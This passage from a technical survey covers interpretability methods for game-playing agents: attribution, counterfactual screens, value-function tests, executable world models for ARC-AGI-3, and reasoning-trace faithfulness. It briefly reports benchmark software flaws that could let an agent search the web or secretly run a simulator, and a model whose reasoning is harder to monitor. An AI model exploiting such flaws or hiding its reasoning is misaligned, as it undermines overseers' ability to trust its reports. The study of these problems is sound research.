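The integral averages the value's sensitivity to the activation as α scales the whole layer up from zero. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). If F is 0.5 + 0.3·coin − 0.2·buzzsaw and both activations are 1, the coin contributes 0.3 and the buzzsaw −0.2. The researchers then grouped the layer's channels into a few features and labeled each feature by looking at the screens that activated it most strongly.

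This helped explain some errors. In one frame, the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching character activated the buzzsaw feature. Other contributions had the wrong sign, possibly because features were correlated. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, a network that adds 1% for each gives nearly the same values as one that adds 3% for the coin and subtracts 1% for the wall.

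To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues removed a feature's direction v from the activations that reach the next layer:

a′ = a − v(v·a)/‖v‖²

They built this step into the network's weights, so it applied in every frame. If v carries information about buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them more often but handle other hazards as before. They also tested the original agent with invisible buzzsaws, which changes the input rather than the weights. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

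| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits had the expected effect. Collisions with right-moving enemies probably rose because enemies can turn around. These results are much stronger evidence than a heat map, because the label predicted a specific failure in thousands of new levels. The explanation is incomplete, because removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39% as many additional failures as making the buzzsaws invisible. The network must also detect buzzsaws in some other way.

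The method worked only on agents trained on many different levels. Raters judged 4–53% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 70–96% in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training forces a network to recognize objects instead of memorizing routes. They call the idea highly unproven, partly because the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

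### Generated counterfactual screens

Researchers can also choose a different action and look for a change to the screen that would make the agent take it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual state as a minimally changed game state in which the agent chooses another given action. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots. The generated screen has one enemy fewer and is supposed to make the agent move right instead.

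Their system first compresses the agent's internal vector into a smaller vector w₀. It then searches for a nearby vector w that makes the desired action a′ likely, by minimizing

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | w))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. Finally, a generator draws a screen from the new action probabilities and a description of the original screen. Training removes as much information about the action as possible from this description. Otherwise, the generator could redraw the original screen without using the new probabilities.

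The search guarantees at most that the internal vector leads to the new action, not that the agent would choose this action if it received the generated screen. That screen isn't a complete input, because the agent takes four frames and the generator draws only one. The generator can also add or remove objects that merely tend to accompany an action in the training data.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows one such failure. This method generated a screen to explain why the agent in Ms. Pac-Man would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man was missing from it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes GANterfactual-RL, one of the later generators designed to produce more realistic images, though realism alone doesn't make an explanation faithful.

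The generated screens may still be useful. Olson and colleagues trained a second Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship but scored about as well as the normal one. People couldn't identify the flawed agent by watching it play, but in a user study the generated screens helped them identify it.

### Expected orderings in Crafter

If an agent receives a list of objects and quantities instead of an image, researchers can change one entry exactly, without a generator. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, and needs food, water and energy to stay healthy. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for each health point gained and minus 0.1 for each one lost.

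They trained the agent with PPO, a common model-free method that trains a policy together with a value function. After 10 billion steps, they froze the agent and recorded 10,000 episodes. Their test of the value function has four steps:

1. Select recorded states with some property, such as a diamond within reach.
2. Make altered copies of each state, for instance without the diamond or without the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.
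3. Use the game's rules to decide how the values of these copies should rank.
4. Count the share of states in which the value function gives that ranking.

The paper reports no chance rates. Those in the table assume that the value function assigns independent random numbers to the copies.

| Expected ordering | Cases | Success | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late-game inventory lowers the value in both an early and a late state | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |
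| Diamond with iron pickaxe has the highest value of four combinations | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe has the highest value of four combinations | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| A ripe plant has a higher value than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Visible water adds most value when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| A visible cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

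All the results are far above chance. The first result requires two comparisons to be correct, each with a chance of one half. A value function that responded to inventory in a consistent but randomly chosen direction would pass 50% of the time, still well below 89.1%. In the last two rows, the added value must be positive and the largest of four, which happens by chance in 15 of 64 cases.

The inventory result fits the way rewards run out in Crafter. The agent has no memory, but a full inventory is a sign that it has already collected many of the one-time rewards. In one episode, the value estimate fell steadily as the agent completed achievements, then stayed near zero until a diamond came into view.

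### Why the agent walks into lava

Of the recorded episodes, 69.0% ended with the agent in lava. The share was 78.0% when the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't. Lava ends an episode at once without a negative reward, while dying slowly gives a reward of −0.1 for each health point lost.

Suppose an agent with full health has completed every achievement. It can earn more reward only by losing health and recovering it. If it loses a point at step D and recovers it at a later step U, the discounted reward is

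−0.1·γᴰ⁻¹ + 0.1·γᵁ⁻¹

With γ at 0.99, this is always negative. Losing a point now and recovering it 20 steps later gives −0.1 + 0.082 = −0.018. Ending the episode gives 0, which is better.

The states just before the agent entered lava mostly fit this account. The predicted value was negative in 71.84% of them. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%, so the agent was probably going to lose health soon, though its health was still full in 57.2%. Naderi and colleagues call states with a negative predicted value "depressed", but the value is only an estimate of future reward. They don't report how often food, water or energy is this low at other times, so it is unclear how unusual these states are. Some of the deaths may also have been accidents.

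They then trained a new agent with an additional penalty of 2 points for dying, including in lava. It no longer ended episodes this way, and it collected diamonds and ate plants much more often. The penalty would discourage careless deaths as well as profitable ones, and the comparison used a single training run. Still, the reward arithmetic gave engineers a specific change to make and a reason to expect it to help.

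### Whether correct orderings amount to a world model

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains an implicit world model. The orderings show that it reflects some consequences of the game's rules, but several of the orderings could come from something much simpler.

Suppose a value function adds 0.6 for a visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe. The four combinations have values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the diamond with the pickaxe always has the highest value. This value function would score 100% on the diamond test even though it adds the full 0.6 for a diamond that the agent cannot mine. A better test would check whether the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it. The finding that inventory items usually lower the value makes a simple sum less likely, but the 95.61% result does not rule it out. The water and food tests are more demanding because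 they compare differences. A value function that always added the same amount for visible water would fail the water test every time.

The choice of orderings matters too. For stone, the value function typically gives a lower value when the agent has the wood pickaxe needed to collect it than when it doesn't. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory effect and to how common stone is, and treat it as a limitation of the method. That may be right, but it means they count successes as evidence of knowledge without necessarily counting failures as evidence against it. The expected ordering can also be wrong, since the true value of a state depends on what this particular agent would do next. Researchers could avoid relying on their own orderings by starting the game many times from each altered state, letting the agent play, and comparing its average return with the estimated value.

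Even if this value function were perfectly accurate, it would leave out much of how the game works. Unlike a world model, it takes no action as input and outputs only one number. It could correctly give a high value to a state with a minable diamond without containing any information about which action mines the diamond or what the map looks like afterwards.

PPO uses the value function to train the policy, but the policy alone chooses the agent's moves. To explain a move, researchers would have to make the same changes to the policy's input and record the action probabilities.

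### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that certain agents must contain information about transitions, whether or not anyone trained them to predict the next state. Their proof also keeps the agent fixed and changes its input, but the input it changes is the goal. It relies on these assumptions:

- The game has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other.
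- The agent sees the full state and accepts goals made up of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charger". A goal can also offer a choice between two such sequences.
- The agent always acts in the same way given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

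Suppose "up" moves a character up with an unknown probability p, and otherwise the character slips. The researcher asks the agent to try "up" ten times from the same square, returning there after each attempt. The agent can succeed in either of two ways, by moving up at most r times or by moving up more than r times. It must commit to one of these, and its actions reveal which. If p is really 0.7, the chances are as follows:

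| r | At most r moves up | More than r moves up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal agent switches from the second option to the first when r reaches 7. An observer can infer from this switch alone that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the rules of the whole game. An agent that is not optimal may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

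For a true probability P and its estimate P̂, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.097. Raising n to 201 halves this bound to 0.048. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.021, which is larger than the probability. An agent can therefore meet the requirement without having learned about rare events.

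The result doesn't hold for agents that handle only immediate goals. To reach a state in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

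Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, since any agent that meets their theorem's conditions has learned a model. Here, having a model means only that the agent's choices across many goals determine the transition probabilities. The theorem does not specify how the agent stores that information or whether it plans with it. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without any dynamics network or imagined future. Richens and colleagues note that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model.

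The theorem also doesn't apply to the Crafter agent, which sees only part of the map, samples its actions at random, and pursues one fixed reward. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and see only part of their environment, and weakens the requirement that they be general. The extended theorem still concerns agents that can pursue a range of goals, and a researcher can't give the Crafter agent a new goal to see how its choice changes.

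When the procedure works, it outputs a list of probabilities. The experiment's small environment has 2,000 of them (20 × 5 × 20), which a person could look through. A game like Crafter has far too many states to list, so people would need a shorter description of its rules.

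## World models and reasons written in code or words

Some systems keep their model of a game in a form people can read, such as a Python program or a list of rules in English. People can find out what such a model predicts without a decoder or a probe. But the program or rules may be wrong about the game, and the system may choose its moves without using them.

These systems learn in different ways, and few of them involve reinforcement learning in the usual sense. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) trains a language model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of its games. The agents for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, are general-purpose language models working in a loop. They write notes and programs as they play, but their weights don't change. *Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) finds rules in gameplay video by search, without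 any agent. The agent in *AXIOM* (2025) learns from its own play but contains no neural network.

### A Python model of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public. Players get no instructions and must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a player takes on each completed level with the number people needed when they first saw the game. Wasted actions lower the score, but computation between actions doesn't.

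Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 a workspace for writing and running Python. A fixed script, which contained nothing specific to any game, sent it instructions to work as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 writes functions that reconstruct the state of the game from the screen, calculate the next state after an action, and draw the predicted screen.
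2. A verifier program replays the recorded actions through these functions and compares the predicted screens with the recorded ones. GPT-5.4 then corrects any mismatches.
3. The script asks GPT-5.4 to simplify the code, for instance by replacing several special cases with one general rule.
4. A planner, which GPT-5.4 also writes, searches the model for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
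5. An executor program carries out the plan in the real game and stops as soon as the screen differs from the prediction.

The third step is an informal version of the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that compresses the observations most. After a few moves, many programs fit all the observations so far, and a simpler one is more likely to work on the next level.

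In MuZero's search tree, future positions are vectors. Here, a reader can draw each planned state as a screen and find the line of code that produced it. However, the plan explains the moves only if GPT-5.4 followed it. GPT-5.4 was instructed to use the executor but could also send actions directly to the game.

The agent fully solved 7 of the 25 public games, with a mean score of 32.58% and a median of 14.65%. It scored 100% on three games and below 5% on nine. Two runs of the same game scored 62.15% and 0.01%. In some runs, GPT-5.4 formed a wrong hypothesis about the objects or the goal early on and kept building on it. In others, its world model was at least partly right, but its planner could not find a solution.

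A revised version of the paper reports new runs and excludes results from earlier test software, which had security flaws that could let an agent discover a game's real name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game as a simulator. An agent that planned with a second copy would not be using the Python model that a reader sees. In the new runs, GPT-5.4 solved 8 games with a mean score of 41.29%, and GPT-5.5 solved 15 with a mean of 58.12%.

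### Two programs that fit the same past

Replay can show that a program is wrong, but it cannot show that the program is right about situations the agent has not tried. Suppose a game piece stands in a corridor of six squares, and the fifth square is blue. Pressing "right" has moved the piece from square 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4. Both of these programs fit:

```python
def program_a(x):
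    return x + 1

def program_b(x):
    if x + 1 == 5:    # the blue square is a wall
        return x
    return x + 1
```

| Square before pressing "right" | Recorded result | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Not yet tried | 5 | 4 |

Both programs pass the replay test perfectly. If the goal is on square 6, a planner using program A will press "right" twice more, while one using program B will look for another route. Simplification would select program A, because nothing observed so far requires program B's special case, but the blue square may really be a wall. The agent can find out by pressing "right" once more, which uses an action and, if the blue square is deadly, ends the attempt.

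*Tycho* (2026), which describes another ARC-AGI-3 system, makes the same distinction. The routes the system's planner finds are consistent with the learned program but may fail in the real game, so the system offers the next planned action only while the real screen matches the one stored with the plan.

Even a large set of recordings may not reveal a world model's errors. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines systems that accept a program once it predicts every transition in a sample of random play. Random play mostly visits common early positions, while a competent planner heads for rare positions deep in the game. A program that models chess with a faulty rule for promoting pawns could pass a test on short random games and then misjudge many endgames.

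Such gaps are easier to find when the model is written as code. A person reading program B can see the special case for square 5 and check whether anything in the recordings supports it. A neural network could make the same prediction without any single part that a person could check in this way.

### What the program adds to play

Rodionov's first agent combined a Python model, simplification and replay checks, so its results could not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four agents to find out:

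- The textual agent keeps a description of the game in words.
- The executable agent also maintains a Python model and a planner.
- The simplification agent does the same and receives regular prompts to simplify its code.
- The verification agent must also reproduce the recorded screens exactly, and it starts with code templates and verifier programs.

All four agents could run Python at any time, but the textual agent did not have to maintain a simulator. Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort, high and extra high. The table gives the mean RHAE in percent.

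| Language model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The language model and its reasoning effort affected the score most. Averaged over the four agents, the score rose from about 34% in the first row to 73% in the last, while the best and worst agents within a row differed by 5 to 14 points. Requiring a Python model did not reliably help, and the textual agent beat the executable one in three of the four rows. Simplification helped except in the weakest setting, where repeated rewriting may have damaged models that were not yet stable.

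The verification agent came first in every row. If all four agents were equally good, the chance that one of them would come first every time is 1 in 64, so the advantage is probably real. Its size is uncertain because each agent played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification agent scored 4.76 on one game where the textual agent scored 90.56. Matching the textual agent on that game would have raised the verification agent's mean by 3.4 points, more than its lead of 2.3.

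The advantage also can't be credited to replay alone, because the verification agent received the templates and a fixed program structure as well. It used about two to three times as many tokens as the textual agent, weighted by price. Its verifier compared the program's predictions with every cell of the recorded 64 × 64 screens but skipped intermediate animation frames. The agent could override visual details that its rules didn't explain, but this triggered a warning. Without the warning, a program could pass by copying in the parts of the recorded screens that it failed to predict.

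In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification agent scored about 99% at both extra high and maximum effort. The textual agent scored 92.34% at extra high effort and 95.97% at maximum effort. At maximum effort, even the textual agent completed all 183 levels, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after these games became public, so its training data may have included information about them. Rodionov therefore limits the conclusion to the public games.

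The textual agent's success shows that a capable language model can play well without maintaining a simulator, so an accurate program in an agent's workspace does not prove that the program determined its moves. The verification agent was instructed to plan with its program, but the controlling script did not enforce this. Researchers could test whether the agent relies on the program by removing a wall from it and checking whether the agent then tries to walk through that wall in the real game.

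### Rules learned from video and from objects

Goel and colleagues extracted readable rules from recordings of Pac-Man and River Raid, an Atari shooting game. Their method first trains a neural network to find the sprites, the small images that make up the screen, and convert each frame into an 8 × 8 grid of symbols. A search then builds a program for each sprite the researchers selected. It adds or removes one if-then statement at a time and keeps changes that bring the predicted grids closer to those of the next few frames.

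For a simplified Pac-Man with one ghost, the search found these rules for the ghost:

- If Pac-Man is on the map, move toward Pac-Man.
- If Pac-Man is next to a power pellet, become a vulnerable blue ghost.
- If next to a blue ghost, become Pac-Man.

The first two describe the game reasonably well. The third is wrong, but it should rarely apply because only one ghost is in play. The researchers replaced numbers in the original output with names such as "Pac-Man". They judged two of the four Pac-Man programs correct, those for the ordinary ghost and the power pellet. The program for the blue ghost makes the ghost disappear when Pac-Man eats it, but in the real game the ghost turns into a pair of eyes.

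In River Raid, the program for the player's bullets correctly moves them upward but also makes them vanish at three particular squares. A reader can see at once that these extra rules come from coincidences in the training video.

The programs were short, averaging 1.75 conditions each in Pac-Man, compared with 73 for an earlier method. But they did not predict the screen better by the paper's measure. When each prediction started from a real frame of a new Pac-Man video, their error was 7.06, compared with 6.91 for the earlier method, which just repeated the previous frame. In longer rollouts, the predictions went completely wrong once the blue ghost or the eyes appeared. The rule language also can't express random events, timing, or the arrival of new objects.

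These programs describe the game, not how anyone plays it.

*AXIOM* builds its model while an agent plays, starting from raw pixels and representing the game as objects and their interactions. It uses mixture models, which treat observations as coming from several distinct groups, and adds groups as needed. On a set of simple games limited to 10,000 steps each, it learned from less experience than the deep reinforcement-learning agents in the comparison. The paper calls the resulting world models interpretable. Dividing a model into objects should make it easier to trace a bad prediction to a particular object, but readers still have to interpret statistical parameters, which are harder to read than an if-then rule.

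### An agent that writes its own rules

The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (CEL) is a small language model, Qwen3-4B. It begins with the list of possible actions and no rules. On each turn, it receives the board, its current list of rules, and a playbook of strategic advice. It writes an assessment of the position, predicts the results of its two most promising moves, and chooses one. The written assessment serves as its value function and the written predictions as its world model.

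In one Minesweeper position, for example, only four squares were still hidden. A revealed square shows how many of its neighbors contain mines. CEL wrote that one hidden square had to be a mine because it was the only hidden neighbor of a 1. The square beside it was safe because it touched another 1 whose single mine was already known. CEL predicted that revealing the safe square would win the game and chose that move. A person can check each step of this argument against the board.

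Every five episodes, CEL compares successful and failed games and rewrites its rules and playbook. It also updates its weights with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The model attempts the same starting position several times, and GRPO makes the text it wrote in the better attempts more likely. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else.

This training was also possible only because the model wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers had it output only a move, its attempts at any given starting position either all succeeded or all failed, so GRPO had no better attempts to reinforce.

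The games used small boards: 5 × 5 with three mines for Minesweeper, 6 × 6 with six holes for Frozen Lake, and 6 × 6 with one box for Sokoban. CEL's success rate peaked at 54% in Minesweeper, 97% in Frozen Lake and 84% in Sokoban, measured over 256 attempts per game. On new layouts, CEL succeeded about 50% of the time in Minesweeper and 94% in Frozen Lake.

The untrained language model won only 26% of Minesweeper games even when given the correct rules. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CEL's discovery of rules and strategies produces a more effective policy. But CEL was also trained, so a fair test of the rule list would train another copy of the model with the correct rules.

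There is better evidence that the rule list matters. Without one, CEL's success rate in Minesweeper stayed low throughout training. With a list that was never revised, the rate rose at first and then fell. It continued to rise only when CEL kept revising the list.

Another experiment shows that the weights matter too. A model trained only on Frozen Lake reached 46.9% in Minesweeper with its weights frozen, updating only its written rules and playbook. The untrained model reached 26% with the correct rules, so training on Frozen Lake probably taught a general skill that also helped in Minesweeper but can't be read in the rule list.

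The list can also be wrong without hurting play. CEL's rules for Frozen Lake describe squares marked H as walls that the player cannot enter, but also describe moving onto one as an immediate loss. Only the second rule is right, because H marks a hole. Both rules give the agent a reason to avoid these squares, which helps explain how it can win despite the contradiction. But a reader cannot tell from the list what happens when the agent steps onto H. CEL's rules for Sokoban also conflict, since pushing a box into a wall has no effect under one rule and loses the game under another.

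### Reading the traces of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Reasoning traces are the text that language models write while working out what to do. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on a separate set of games that is not fully public. People first wrote a correct strategy for each public game. Coding agents then compared the traces with these strategies, and a person checked the findings.

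ARC Prize found three common failures. In the most frequent, a model identified what an action did but did not work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two by pointing the container in the right direction and then pouring.

The second kind of failure was confusing an unfamiliar game with a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

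In the third failure, Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly describing a click as teleporting its character. The level was easy enough to solve with this theory. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 never recovered from its mistake. As with the two programs for the corridor, its early success did not show whether its rule was right.

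The traces also showed a difference that is not visible in the scores. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but moved on to others without acting on it. An engineer might therefore make Opus 4.7 test its theory and make GPT-5.5 settle on one.

This analysis is useful for forming hypotheses about the two models, but ARC Prize does not report how many times each of the three failures occurred. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so its traces came from separate runs in a mode that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly, which may have changed how it played. A theory in a trace may also fit the model's actions without having caused them.

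Later models score far higher. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when the surrounding software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Earlier reasoning therefore probably influences later moves, although both settings changed at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for that model. Scores depend partly on the surrounding software, but the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 clearly don't reflect a limit of language models in general.

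### Whether written reasons match the computation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's other answers. The study used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and one set contained moral dilemmas.

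In each test, a model answered a question and explained its answer. An observer, which was another language model, then predicted the first model's answer to a related question that differed in one or two details. It did this once with the explanation and once without. The researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, so the gain is 30%.

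Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to a gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. The gain can't always reach 100%, because some models don't always answer the same question the same way. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, and the researchers estimated a maximum of 77.8%.

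About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

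To test whether the explanations were faithful as well as useful, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes were only slightly less helpful, reducing the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

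The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that models have some special knowledge of their own reasoning. The difference was consistent, so they may well be right. But the substitute explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, and they were written without access to the computation they explained. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from describing a sensible way to reach the answer, one that the original model often follows too.

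OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

Researchers can test whether a written reason affects an agent's move in a game by editing the reason before the agent moves. In CEL's Minesweeper position, they could swap the words "mine" and "safe" in the description of two hidden squares and let the model continue. If the model then picked the square now described as safe, the written reason would be guiding its choice. If it still revealed the square that was really safe, the move must have come from something other than the written reason.

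## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the agent does

Researchers can test a trace by checking whether people who have it predict the agent's next actions, its goal or its failures better than people who don't. A computer program can take the place of the people. This test works for search trees, decoded frames, heat maps and written reasons. Unlike testing a written reason by editing it, it doesn't require researchers to control the running agent.

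If a trace doesn't improve readers' predictions of what the agent does, it gives them no usable information about the agent's behavior, even if it looks clear. Improved predictions don't guarantee that the trace is faithful. For example, the rule "the agent follows the ball" improves predictions in ordinary Pong but is unfaithful.

### What to ask people to predict

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared several questions for testing whether people can predict an agent's behavior. The simplest is what the agent will do next, because running the policy gives the correct answer. But people may find the next action easy to guess, and one action out of thousands reveals little about the agent's goal. Researchers can instead train several agents on different rewards and ask which reward a given agent learned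 to collect. They can also ask about sub-goals, such as crossing a bridge, but there is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so someone may have to label them by hand. Finally, they can ask what change to the game would make the agent act differently, then check the answer by making the change and running the policy again.

The trace used in a prediction test must not contain the answer. If a sentence names the next action, predicting that action is trivial, and a counterfactual screen already shows what would have to change. A MuZero search tree has the same problem because its most visited move is usually the one the agent plays. A fair question about the tree would concern a later move or a different position.

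Many studies ask participants only how satisfied or confident they feel. Gyevnar and Towers accept such ratings as a record of preferences, but the ratings can depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them, and they don't show whether an explanation serves its purpose.

### Control groups and placebos

A convincing prediction test has four features:

- The situations are new to the participants, and nobody used them to develop the explanation method.
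- One group predicts without any trace.
- A placebo group gets a genuine trace of the same kind and length, but from another episode.
- The researchers state the chance level, meaning the score of someone who guesses at random or always gives the most common answer.

Few studies compare an explanation with a placebo. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems* (2018) found that most compared an explanation only with no explanation. It traces the idea of a placebo to an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even when the reason contained no information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation only with none is misleading, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than none.

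Suppose an agent moves through a maze and participants predict whether it will go up, down, left or right. Random guessing gives 25%. If the agent goes right in 40% of the test situations, always answering "right" gives 40%, so that is the level to beat. The groups score as follows:

| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No trace | 45% |
| Trace from another episode (placebo) | 58% |
| Trace of the situation in question | 60% |

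The correct trace improves predictions by 15 points, but any trace from this agent improves them by 13, so only 2 points come from the content of the correct trace. Without the placebo group, the researchers would credit the trace with all 15. Some of the 13 points may come from participants looking at the maze longer when they have something to read. The placebo may also contain real information about the agent's general habits, such as a tendency to stay close to walls. A second placebo, from a different agent, would help separate these explanations.

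Even the 2-point difference could be due to chance, because with 1,000 independent answers per group, its standard error is about 2.2 points. The researchers would need about 9,500 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a placebo control of this kind outside games. Language models read explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use and answered questions about the forecasts. They answered correctly 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct one, and 45.8% with one from a different forecast. None of these differences was statistically significant. The language models were more confident with an explanation, whatever its content. In another experiment, with abnormal input data, explanations seemed to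 make the models worse at recognizing unreliable forecasts.

People may react differently from language models, but there are signs of the same problem. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews the few studies that gave people placebo explanations, including one that found these explanations could lead to misplaced trust. The substitute explanations that Mayne and colleagues used with language models were a stricter control than a random placebo because each came from a model that had given the same answer.

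### Predicting five moves in Sokoban

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) used neural networks instead of people to make the predictions. They compared four agents that play Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned world model; MuZero uses a fixed search procedure, while Thinker learns its procedure. The DRC plans implicitly, in its memory. IMPALA is a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

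For each agent, the researchers trained predictors on up to 50,000 recorded steps and tested them on 10,000 others. Each predictor received the current screen and action and predicted the next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. With five possible actions at each step, random guessing would succeed on average once in 3,125 attempts.

Some predictors also received the agent's inner state. This was the most visited line of the search for MuZero, everything imagined before the move for Thinker, the memory after each internal tick for the DRC, and the output of the last convolutional layer for IMPALA.

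MuZero's plan raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. MuZero searches again before every move and can change its plan, so the result also shows that it usually keeps to its plan for several steps. Thinker's plans helped about as much.

The inner states of the DRC and IMPALA improved action prediction only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or may only represent the screen in a form that is easier to learn from. IMPALA's improvement makes the second explanation plausible for both agents. Better prediction from the DRC's memory is therefore weak evidence of a plan. The interventions described earlier, which changed the agent's route, are much stronger evidence.

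In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The explicit plans again improved the predictions, but the inner states of the DRC and IMPALA did not. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so representing it would have done little to help these agents earn reward.

### Simulating the agent instead of reading it

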